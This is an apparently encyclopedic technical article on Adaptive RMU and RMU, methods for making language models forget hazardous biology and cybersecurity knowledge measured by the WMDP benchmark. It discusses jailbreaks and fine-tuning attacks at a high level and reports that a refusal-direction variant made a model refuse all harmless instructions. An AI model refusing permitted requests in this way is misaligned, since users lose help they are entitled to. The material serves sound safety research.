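# Adaptive RMU: a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models

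## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and the RMU method

Adaptive RMU is a method for making a large language model fail on a chosen body of knowledge, such as facts useful for building biological weapons, while leaving its other knowledge intact. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. It belongs to machine unlearning, the field that studies how to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest without retraining it from scratch. Adaptive RMU modifies one part of an earlier method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge that most later work in this area also uses.

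### Why unlearn, and why not retrain

Interest in unlearning first grew out of privacy regulation, and most early methods erased individual records or facts. Li and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge of a whole domain because they worried that a model able to troubleshoot a virology experiment for a researcher could do the same for an attacker.

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get around the refusals with specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks. Developers can also filter dangerous texts out of the training data, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of texts) may put the information back. A company that serves a model over the internet can instead apply unlearning as the last step before release, after any fine-tuning, so that even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge.

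Unlearning hazardous knowledge makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since much of that knowledge is dual-use, especially in computer security. Li and colleagues suggested that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

The most direct way to remove knowledge from a model is to retrain it from scratch without the texts that contain that knowledge. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, describe this as the gold standard but say it requires too much computation for modern language models. The computation grows with the size of both the dataset and the network, and every new removal request would require another full training run. Hazardous knowledge is also hard to exclude because it is scattered over many documents in web-scale training data,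 so there is no clear list of texts to leave out.

Unlearning methods therefore start from the trained model and two samples of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains text on which the model should stay unchanged.

### Layers, representations and norms

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms every vector with a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. Much of this research uses Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with 32 layers and vectors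 of 4,096 numbers.

A layer's representation of an input, written h, is the vector the layer produces for that input. Early representations stay fairly close to the words themselves, and later ones contain more of the information the model uses to predict the next token.

A representation is a vector, so it has a direction and a length. The length is called the norm, written ||h||, and equals the square root of the sum of the squares of the vector's numbers. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5, while (6, 8) points in the same direction and has norm 10. RMU changes both the direction and the norm of representations. In most of their writing about RMU, researchers discuss which of these changes causes the unlearning.

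### WMDP, its texts and MMLU

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

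The questions are proxies because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous kind. The biology part includes viral reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence) and research that makes pathogens more transmissible. The cybersecurity part covers the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what an intruder does after breaking in.

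To check that WMDP works as a proxy, the team used 122 biology questions that it had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that a lower WMDP score reflects less knowledge of more dangerous material, at least for questions in the same format. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

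The unlearning does not use the questions themselves. For biology, the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including the papers from which the team had generated questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The team found these with search terms such as "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration", had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content, and kept those rated 9 or above. The main experiments have no chemistry forget set, because Li and colleagues were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

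The usual retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers and programming texts, but RMU performed better when the retain set differed clearly in content from the forget set, since closely related texts tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. The drawback is that Wikitext does not mark the boundary between bioweapons research and ordinary virology, as the biology papers might have, and RMU also removed a good deal of introductory virology and computer security knowledge.

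MMLU is the standard test of what a model still knows after unlearning. It covers general knowledge in 57 subjects and, like WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions with four options. A successful method lowers the WMDP score towards 25%, the score expected from random guessing, and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

### The RMU loss

RMU is a fine-tuning method. It starts with two copies of the model. One copy, the frozen model, never changes and serves as a reference. Training adjusts the other so as to reduce a single number, the loss:

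L = mean over the forget set of ||h(x_F) − c·u||² + α · mean over the retain set of ||h(x_R) − h_frozen(x_R)||²

Here x_F is a text from the forget set and x_R is a text from the retain set. The vectors h(x_F) and h(x_R) are their representations in the model being trained, at a chosen layer l called the unlearn layer. The vector h_frozen(x_R) is the frozen model's representation of x_R at the same layer. Dang and colleagues use h for the average representation over all tokens in a text, whereas Li and colleagues compute the squared distance for each token and then average the distances.

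The first term is the forget loss. The vector u is the random direction, which has length 1, and the coefficient c is a fixed number, so c·u is a target vector of length c. Writing θ for the angle between h and u, the squared distance to the target expands to

||h − c·u||² = ||h||² − 2c·||h||·cos θ + c²

The forget loss is zero only when h points along u and has norm c. If c is 6.5 and a hazardous text starts with a representation of norm 2 at right angles to u, its forget loss is 2² + 6.5² = 46.25. Training can bring that to zero only by turning the representation and making it more than three times as long. Every forget text has the same target, so if the loss reached zero, h would be the same for every hazardous passage.

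The second term is the retain loss. It starts at zero, because the two copies of the model start out identical, and grows as the changing weights shift the representations of harmless text. The retain weight α sets how much that shift adds to the total loss. With α at 1200, an average squared shift of only 0.01 adds 12.

Li and colleagues draw each entry of u from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then scale the vector to length 1. They do this once, before training, and keep u fixed throughout. Because all its entries are positive, the direction of u varies less from draw to draw than a uniformly random direction would. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any two draws of u have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while two uniformly random directions would have one near zero.

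Training then alternates between one update on biology texts and one on cybersecurity texts, for a few hundred updates in total. Only layers l, l−1 and l−2 change. Layers above l are not trained because they cannot affect a loss measured at l. Lower layers could affect it, but Li and colleagues found three layers sufficient, and leaving out the others saves enough memory to make the method practical on a model with 34 billion parameters. They trained only the MLPs in these three layers because they believed MLPs hold most of a model's knowledge.

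The authors chose the settings by search, trying unlearn layers from the third to the last. They arrived at these values:

| Model | Unlearn layer l | Coefficient c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

Later papers mostly reuse the settings in the Zephyr-7B row. The coefficient c is hard to choose for a new model because the loss doesn't indicate a suitable value. Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B use the same unlearn layer, but their coefficients differ by a factor of 46. A single value also doesn't work for every layer of a model. With c at 6.5, RMU stops working in the deeper layers of Zephyr-7B, and Adaptive RMU aims to fix this problem.

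### Why it works, according to its authors

The first release of the WMDP paper, in March 2024, described a more elaborate predecessor of RMU called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). CUT used a target direction meant to capture the absence of expertise. It computed this direction by giving the frozen model the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then subtracting the expert representation from the novice one. CUT added a multiple of this vector to the original representation of each hazardous text and trained the model to produce the sum.

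After further experiments, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT's performance came from "increasing the norm of the activations, rather than steering towards a particular direction". They reported the same performance when they replaced the novice direction with a random one and kept the target's length the same. This simpler method became RMU. They attribute its effect to unusually large representations in the early layers, which are hard for the later layers to process.

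Measurements on Yi-34B fit this. After about 200 updates, the norms of representations on the forget set rose sharply. The norms on harmless biology and programming texts stayed close to those of the frozen model, even though the retain loss used only Wikitext.

The swap of directions is good evidence that the direction's meaning is unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that increasing the length alone is enough, because RMU also turns every hazardous representation towards u, and its loss cannot reach zero without both changes. CUT gives some support to the authors' view that length is what matters, because its target was the original representation plus a large vector, so the method did not depend on sending every hazardous text to the same point. A cleaner test would lengthen the representations and turn them in separate experiments. This matters in practice because, if the increase in length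 is what disables the model, a target shorter than the original representation should do little.

### RMU as a baseline in 2026

Two years on, RMU remains a standard point of comparison and is still hard to beat on WMDP, the benchmark introduced with it. Tang and Khanna compared it with ten newer variants on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, using Zephyr-7B. The variants were five existing unlearning methods, each tested with and without a loss term that Tang and Khanna designed to push the representations of forget texts away from those of retain texts. For RMU, they used the model its authors had published. RMU came first with a score of 0.677. SimNPO, which trains the model to give low probability to the forget texts, came second with 0.674 when combined with the new term.

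The score is the harmonic mean of MMLU accuracy and a forget score, which measures how far WMDP accuracy has fallen from its original value towards 25%. Of the two leading methods, SimNPO with the extra term had the higher forget score (0.949 against 0.832), while RMU kept more general knowledge (0.571 on MMLU against 0.522). Their combined scores differ by 0.003, which is too small a gap to rank them. On another benchmark, the SimNPO variant's results had a standard deviation of 0.005 across random seeds.

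RMU does worse when the task is to forget particular texts. On TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors, RMU scored 0.704 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the best method scored 0.813. RMU also trailed on MUSE, which uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. The way TOFU is scored may explain the results there. RMU gave the correct answers less probability than any other method in the comparison, but TOFU also rewards behaving like a model retrained without the texts, and RMU did this least well. This matters less for hazardous knowledge, where the aim is only to make the model fail.

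Even on WMDP, RMU does not always perform best. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which appeared in November, presents a method called UUE that uses the same forget texts and retain set (Wikitext). On both Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, UUE reached lower accuracy than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU.

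## Matching the target vector to the size of the representation

Adaptive RMU keeps the fixed random direction u of RMU's target vector but replaces the fixed length c with one that depends on how large the representation was before training.

### Where a fixed length fails

Dang and colleagues arrived at this change by testing RMU on Zephyr-7B with each layer from 3 to 31 as the unlearn layer. They kept c at 6.5 and tracked the norms of the forget-set representations during training. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31.

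The norms of the forget-set representations differed between the same two groups of layers. In the early layers, they started below 6.5 and grew rapidly towards it. In the middle and later layers, they started above 6.5 and did not change. The authors concluded that the forget loss fails to converge when the norm exceeds c, and that c should therefore be larger than the norm. Dang's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, repeats this explanation but describes its answers about RMU's workings and limits as partial.

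Dang and colleagues found that a larger c lowers WMDP accuracy further but also significantly lowers MMLU accuracy, so setting c very high at every layer would not solve the problem.

### The adaptive target

Adaptive RMU replaces c with a multiple of the original norm:

L = mean over the forget set of ||h(x_F) − β·||h_frozen(x_F)||·u||² + α · mean over the retain set of ||h(x_R) − h_frozen(x_R)||²

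The scaling factor β is chosen before training, and the retain loss is the same as in RMU. The norm comes from the frozen model, so the target stays fixed as the other copy is trained. If the norm came from the model being trained, the target would change with the representation, and a representation of length zero would make the forget loss zero.

The procedure is short:

1. Draw the random direction u, scale it to length 1 and keep it.
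2. Take a batch of forget texts and a batch of retain texts, and compute their representations at layer l in both copies of the model.
3. Multiply the frozen model's norm for the forget text by β to get the length of the target, then compute the loss.
4. Update the weights in layers l, l−1 and l−2 to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has had 500 updates.

Dang and colleagues used batches of four texts, a learning rate of 0.00005 and RMU's usual retain weight of 1200. They tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for β = 5.

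"On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning" states that Adaptive RMU requires no more computation than RMU, because training can calculate the target length in the first iteration and store it. If training reuses that value for all later texts, the method amounts to RMU with a coefficient measured from the model instead of chosen by hand. If each text gets its own length, as the formula implies, the frozen model has to process every forget text once, which RMU does not require.

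The norm in the formula can also be measured in more than one way. Dang and colleagues average h over the tokens in a text, so each text has a single norm. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), who used Adaptive RMU in an unlearning competition, wrote the loss separately for each token in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, so each token has its own target length. The two versions can give different lengths. If a text has two tokens with representations (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has norm 5, but their average is (3, 0), which has norm 3. With β at 5, the target length is 25 for each token in Dosajh and Sanghi's version and 15 for the whole text in Dang and colleagues' version.

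### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two losses behave. Suppose a hazardous text has a representation of norm 2 at an early layer and norm 20 at a late one, both at right angles to u. RMU uses c = 6.5 and Adaptive RMU uses β = 5.

Training reduces the squared distance between h and a target t by pushing h in the direction 2(t − h). The 2t part of this push points along u and has twice the norm of t. The −2h part points opposite to h, shortening it, and has twice the norm of h.

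| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of h | 2 | 20 |
| RMU target length | 6.5 (3.25 times the norm) | 6.5 (0.325 times the norm) |
| Adaptive RMU target length | 10 (5 times the norm) | 100 (5 times the norm) |
| Push along u, RMU | 13 | 13 |
| Push along u, Adaptive RMU | 20 | 200 |
| Push against h, both methods | 4 | 40 |

Under RMU, the push along u is more than three times the push against h at the early layer, but only about a third as large at the late layer. Under Adaptive RMU, the push along u is five times the push against h at both layers. So at the late layer, RMU mostly shortens the representation, while Adaptive RMU mostly adds a long vector along u.

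### Why training stalls

In the toy example, RMU has to change the representation differently at late layers, but this does not explain why training fails there. The squared distance has a single minimum, at h = c·u, whether the norm of h starts below or above c. At the late layer, the RMU forget loss starts at 20² + 6.5² = 442.25, and both turning and shortening the representation would reduce it. A norm above c therefore cannot by itself stop the loss from converging.

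Something else must keep the representation from moving. Dang and colleagues did not test the possible causes separately, so the explanation below is an inference from the loss and the training setup.

One possible explanation is that only three layers are trained. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so much of the representation at layer 20 comes from layers that training doesn't change. To shorten the representation, the trained layers would have to cancel most of what the earlier layers contributed, which differs from text to text. Lengthening it is easier because the trained layers can add the same large vector along u to the representation of every hazardous text. Dang and colleagues list the restriction to three layers as a limitation, but only because it may hide other interesting behaviour.

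Another possible explanation is the number of updates. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each update, for a total of about 0.025 over 500 updates. Longer training might let RMU shorten the representations. But distance alone is a poor explanation, because Adaptive RMU's targets at late layers are much further away and it has the same 500 updates.

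The retain weight α may matter more. Suppose α is 1200 and training shifts the representation of a harmless text by 1% of its norm. If the norm is 2, the squared shift is 0.0004, which adds 0.48 to the loss after weighting. If the norm is 20, the same relative shift adds 48, a hundred times as much. Adaptive RMU's forget loss also grows a hundredfold between the two layers of the toy example, from 104 to 10,400, so the balance between forgetting and retaining stays the same. RMU's forget loss grows less than tenfold, from 46.25 to 442.25, so the same α constrains RMU much more than Adaptive RMU at late layers.

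If this is the main cause, a smaller α should make RMU work at late layers, even with c at 6.5. If the main cause is instead the number of trained layers, a smaller α should help little and training more layers should help more. Either result would clarify whether the target's length matters in itself or only through its effect on the rest of the loss.

### A formula for the coefficient

Dang and colleagues also tried to derive the best c for a given layer. They started from noise sensitivity, a measure of how much later layers' output changes when a vector ξ is added to a representation. Let ĥ be the average representation of the forget texts at layer l, and let g be the function that the layers from l up to some later layer k apply to it. The noise sensitivity is

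||g(ĥ + ξ) − g(ĥ)||² / ||g(ĥ)||²

The analysis behind Adaptive RMU assumes that a well-trained RMU model turns every forget-set representation into c·u + ε, where ε is a small error. Unlearning therefore adds the noise ξ = c·u + ε − ĥ.

The paper next treats unlearning as minimising the noise sensitivity. This premise is hard to accept if ĥ is the original representation, which the paper describes as fixed. A small value would mean that the later layers produce almost the same output as before, so the model would still know the answer. If ĥ is instead the representation in the model being trained, it moves towards the target. The difference would then shrink to zero for any c that training can reach, so the argument would not favour one value of c over another.

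The function g is too complicated to solve for c, so the authors replace it with a linear approximation. They use the Jacobian J, the matrix of g's derivatives at ĥ, which predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input. The numerator becomes ||J(c·u + ε − ĥ)||², a quadratic in c. Setting its derivative to zero gives

c = (||J(ĥ − ε)|| / ||J·u||) · cos(J·u, J(ĥ − ε))

The algebra is correct, but the approximation is reliable only near ĥ, and RMU moves representations a long way. In the toy example, the early representation has norm 2 and its target is almost 7 away.

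The ratio in the formula is positive, so the authors infer that a larger c goes with a larger cosine. They add that if J roughly preserves angles, a larger c should also bring the representation closer to the direction u. But the formula gives the best c for a given angle between u and the original representation, so it doesn't show that choosing a larger c changes that angle.

The formula gives little support for Adaptive RMU's long targets. In the simple case where J leaves vectors unchanged and ε is zero, the formula reduces to c = ||ĥ||·cos(u, ĥ), which is never larger than the norm of ĥ and is zero when u and ĥ are at right angles. With β at 5, Adaptive RMU uses a target five times as long as that norm.

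Dang and colleagues trained RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B with c at 1, 2, 5 and 10, and computed the cosine between u and the representations of forget texts. The cosines rose with c, and at 5 and 10 most were close to 1. This agrees with the predicted link between c and direction, but there is a simpler explanation. A longer vector added along u makes up more of the representation, whatever happens in later layers. If training adds a vector of length c along u and leaves an old part of length 2 at right angles to it, the cosine is c/√(c² + 4), which is 0.45, 0.71, 0.93 and 0.98 for the four values of c.

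A further experiment gives better support for scaling the target. The authors added noise of a fixed size to the average forget-set representation in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that deeper layers were less sensitive to it. They inferred that deeper layers need a larger c. The lower sensitivity is consistent with the growth in norms, since noise of length 1 is half the size of a representation with norm 2 but only a twentieth the size of a representation with norm 20. The experiment does not determine how much longer the target should be at deeper layers.

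### How much tuning it saves

Dang and colleagues say Adaptive RMU needs L times less tuning than RMU, where L is the number of layers. They reason that RMU requires a search over both c and the unlearn layer, whereas Adaptive RMU requires a search only over β once the layer is given. This comparison counts the choice of layer as part of the search for RMU but not for Adaptive RMU.

Suppose a developer wants to try four coefficients at each layer from 3 to 31. RMU needs 4 × 29 = 116 training runs. Adaptive RMU also needs four runs to choose β at one layer, but if that value works at the other 28 layers, each of them needs only one run, for a total of 32. The Adaptive RMU paper uses β = 5 across layers, which gives some support for reusing one value. However, that value was found by grid search, and the paper acknowledges that the problem of choosing the target vector's length is therefore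 not fully solved.

The choice of layer still matters, as Dosajh and Sanghi's competition entry shows. They had to remove invented stories, fake personal details and real documents from two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. On the smaller model, which has 16 layers, they tried all 14 sets of three consecutive layers. The overall score, an average of forgetting, privacy and MMLU scores, ranged from 0.268 for layers 10–12 to 0.554 for layers 12–14 (counting from 0). The best layers scored higher mainly on privacy, which measures how hard it is to tell whether a text was in the model's training data. Dosajh and Sanghi named layers 24–26 as the best for the larger model, although they say that limited computing power confined their experiments to the smaller one. They finished fourth on both leaderboards and praised the method for needing little tuning, but they had tested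 every possible set of layers on the smaller model.

In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), Tian and Zhou criticise representation-based methods for offering no guidance on where in the model to unlearn. They call RMU's choice of layer "result-oriented", meaning that it was based on which layer scored best. The criticism also applies to Adaptive RMU, which sets the target vector's length for a layer but does not select the layer. Their method looks for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that matter most for hazardous text. It attaches adjustable multipliers to all the heads, trains only those multipliers on the forget set, and selects the heads whose multipliers grow largest. The method still applies an RMU loss at a chosen layer, so it guides only part of the decision about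 where to unlearn.

The problem was still open in late 2026. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chose their coefficients by grid search and left a principled way of choosing the layer to future work. Their target was the original representation plus c times a vector of length 1, and they searched for c between 30 and 50 at layer 15 of Zephyr-7B and between 2,500 and 2,900 at layer 30. With a random vector and c = 35, WMDP accuracy at layer 15 fell from 54.4% to 29.9%, so a hand-picked fixed length can work in the middle of the model. At layer 30, accuracy was still 47.9% with c = 2,600, so a long target may not be enough close to the output.

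### Whether the direction matters

*Beyond forgetting* also tests the direction of the target vector, which Adaptive RMU leaves unchanged. Li and colleagues had already replaced CUT's novice direction with a random one without losing performance. The 2026 experiments instead replace the random direction with one that has a meaning.

To find a direction for truthfulness, the researchers recorded layer 7 representations of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the truthfulness vector. As in CUT, the target was the original representation plus a multiple of this vector. They also tried the vector in RMU.

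| Zephyr-7B, unlearn layer 7 | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Original representation plus random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Original representation plus truthfulness vector | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| RMU with random vector | 26.5 | 55.3 |
| RMU with truthfulness vector | 24.9 | 53.8 |

The random vector gave the lower WMDP score in one comparison and the truthfulness vector did in the other, both by small margins. Forgetting at this layer therefore depends little on what the direction means. This supports changing only the vector's length, as Adaptive RMU does, although the experiments did not use the adaptive loss. The direction mattered more at layer 30, where the truthfulness vector reduced WMDP accuracy to 32.0%, compared with 47.9% for the random vector at the same c.

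The target vector's direction has to stay the same during training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every update, WMDP accuracy fell only to 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed vector. The representations also stayed almost parallel to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the vectors come evenly from all directions, their average is zero, so the target that minimises the average squared distance is the original representation.

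The choice of direction had a much larger effect on the model's other behaviour. The truthfulness vector raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of TruthfulQA by 6.6 percentage points on average, while a random vector raised it by 0.1. Unlearning with a vector associated with refusal raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on a set of harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%. The retain loss therefore did not confine the effect to hazardous texts, even though the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, from 63.8% to 62.5%.

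Random directions can have side effects too. One Mistral-7B model unlearned with a random vector answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive film reviews it had to classify, whereas the original model always gave one of the two answers. On negative reviews, a Mistral-7B model unlearned with a random vector did this only 0.5% of the time.

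## How much was forgotten and how much was kept

Dang and colleagues compared Adaptive RMU with RMU and three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. They used layer 7 as the unlearn layer for both RMU and Adaptive RMU, and took the older methods' scores from the WMDP paper.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Biology (%) | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
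| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

LLMU trains the model to give the forget texts low probability and to continue them with unrelated text, while keeping its output on ordinary text steady. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) involves no training and shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other text. All three methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge than RMU did and damaged general knowledge more. LLMU may have done poorly partly because Li and colleagues cut each text to 200 characters when they adapted it.

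### Reading the scores against chance

RMU's WMDP scores were already close to chance (25%), so Adaptive RMU had little room to improve. The original model's biology score was 38.7 points above chance. RMU removed 90% of that margin, and Adaptive RMU removed all of it. On cybersecurity, RMU removed 79% of the margin and Adaptive RMU removed 92%. The extra forgetting lowered the MMLU score by another 1.8 points. RMU kept 96% of the original model's margin over chance on that test, and Adaptive RMU kept 91%.

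Adaptive RMU's biology score of 23.7% is no better than a score of 25%, because random guessing on 1,273 questions gives a score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can only avoid the right answers reliably if it still recognises them. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) therefore ranks methods by how close their WMDP accuracy is to 25%. Its results also show why WMDP scores should be read alongside MMLU scores. In its biology test, RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 24.7%, but MMLU fell from 57.7% to 23.0%, so the model had lost its general knowledge too.

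The MMLU average can hide losses in single subjects. When Li and colleagues tested CUT, RMU's predecessor, the average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% and college biology from 65.3% to 64.6%, but virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. The Adaptive RMU paper gives only the average for its WMDP experiments, so it doesn't show which subjects account for the extra 1.8 points.

### Later comparisons on Zephyr-7B

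Two later papers reran both methods on the same model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used them as baselines for a new method in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*. They searched for the best target size for each method, trying values from 1 to 170 in steps of 10, although they also mention a fixed c of 7.5 for RMU. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), from the group that proposed Adaptive RMU, used both methods as starting points for a study of robustness, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. The WMDP figures below are averages of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

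| Experiment | RMU: WMDP (%) | RMU: MMLU (%) | Adaptive RMU: WMDP (%) | Adaptive RMU: MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2024 | 28.8 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 55.0 |
| Comparison with tuning, 2025 | 28.4 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Robustness study, 2025 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 28.6 | 56.7 |

RMU's results hardly vary between experiments. Adaptive RMU removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU in the two experiments where it also preserved less general knowledge, and it matched RMU on both tests in the third. This suggests that the two methods offer a similar trade-off at layer 7, and that changing the target length only shifts the balance between forgetting and keeping. One could test this directly by raising c in RMU until its MMLU score also fell to 55.0%, then comparing the WMDP scores.

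The robustness study also includes eight tests of other abilities, including common sense, reading and school science. Adaptive RMU's largest loss was 1.4 points, on the harder half of a science test called ARC. Adaptive RMU therefore does little damage to scores on multiple-choice tests of ordinary topics, at least when the questions contain no words typical of the forget set.

### Results across layers

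Averaged over layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU's accuracy was 13.1 points lower than RMU's on biology and 3.6 points lower on cybersecurity. Over layers 11 to 31, the differences were 15.6 and 9.6 points. Dang and colleagues report overall differences of 14.3 and 6.6 points, giving the two groups equal weight even though the second contains 21 of the 29 layers. Weighting every layer equally gives 14.9 and 7.9 points.

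The biology difference at layer 7 was only 5.1 points, so the other early layers must have differed by about 14 points on average. RMU evidently removed less knowledge at those layers than at layer 7, which Li and colleagues had chosen for it.

At the later layers, Adaptive RMU removes much more knowledge than RMU but still leaves a lot in the model. RMU had little effect there, so biology accuracy after RMU must have stayed near the original 63.7%. Adaptive RMU's average is 15.6 points lower than RMU's, which puts it at about 48%, or 23 points above chance.

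The comparison also favours Adaptive RMU because Dang and colleagues tuned β but kept RMU's c at 6.5 for every layer. In the group's later experiments, a longer fixed target worked at layer 15, so some of the gain at the later layers probably comes from the target being longer rather than from its length depending on the norm.

### "Most layers" in other models

Dang and colleagues say that Adaptive RMU makes unlearning effective for most layers. Their appendix gives results for layers 3 to 31 of three other models, all with β set to 5. The table counts the layers at which biology accuracy fell below 40%. That threshold is lenient, so the last column lists the layers at which both WMDP scores were at or below 30% and MMLU was within 5 points of its original value.

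| Model | Original WMDP-Biology (%) | Layers with biology below 40% | Layers meeting the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8 | 17 of 29 | 7, 9, 13, 14, 19 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 16 of 29 | 5, 6, 7, 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 | 8 of 29 | 5, 6, 7 |

The claim holds narrowly for Yi-6B and Mistral-7B under the lenient threshold, but it fails for Llama-3-8B under that threshold and for all three models under the stricter one. Layer 7, which RMU normally uses on models of this size, is the only layer that meets the stricter threshold in every model. Unlearning at layer 31 removed little biology knowledge from any of the models.

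Unlearning at neighbouring layers sometimes gave very different results. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was about 26% after unlearning at layer 7 or 9, but 63.3% at layer 8, almost as high as in the original model. In Mistral-7B, unlearning at layer 11 reduced biology accuracy to 27.6% but also reduced MMLU from 58.7% to 35.1%, whereas MMLU was 54.5% at layer 12. Unlearning at layers 3 and 4 of the same model reduced biology accuracy to below 30% but left cybersecurity near 42%, about 2 points below its original value.

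Adaptive RMU already adjusts the target for the norm, so differences in norm alone are unlikely to explain these jumps. Some of them may be due to the random choice of the direction u, since the appendix gives only one result per layer. Repeating the runs with several random directions would show how much of the pattern is due to the layers.

### Newer models and a collapse on Mistral-7B

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested RMU and Adaptive RMU on Mistral-7B and three newer models. They used the WMDP forget sets with Wikitext as the retain set, and combined the two accuracies, in per cent, into one score:

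score = (1 − (WMDP − 25)/75) × (MMLU − 25)/75

Both factors stay between 0 and 1. The first rises as hazardous knowledge disappears, and the second rises with general knowledge. The score's useful range is narrow, from 0.28 for the original Mistral-7B to about 0.45 for perfect unlearning with no loss on MMLU. The original model doesn't start at zero because the score gives credit for hazardous questions it could never answer.

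| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cosine variant, Atil and colleagues' own method, replaces RMU's squared distance with 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the representation and u. It makes the same change in the retain loss. The length of the target cancels out of the cosine, so the method needs neither c nor β. It also adjusts the retain weight α during training, because the best value differed a lot between models. The method scored highest on three models but ruined Llama-3.1-8B.

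Adaptive RMU changed the scores of the three newer models by at most 0.03. On Mistral-7B it scored 0.00, which is possible only if MMLU accuracy fell to about 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. This conflicts with the original paper, where Adaptive RMU at layer 7 of Mistral-7B reached 26.3% on both WMDP tests and 55.7% on MMLU. Those accuracies would give a score of 0.40, the same as RMU's in the newer experiment.

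The published settings don't explain the conflict. Both groups used a learning rate of 0.00005, but Atil and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, while Dang and colleagues stopped after 500 updates. Atil and colleagues do not give the unlearn layer or β for Adaptive RMU. A bad choice of layer could cause much of the damage, as the original result at layer 11 of Mistral-7B shows, and so could a large β or longer training. Adaptive RMU was meant to need little tuning, but it had almost no effect on three models and broke the fourth.

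### Forgetting school subjects

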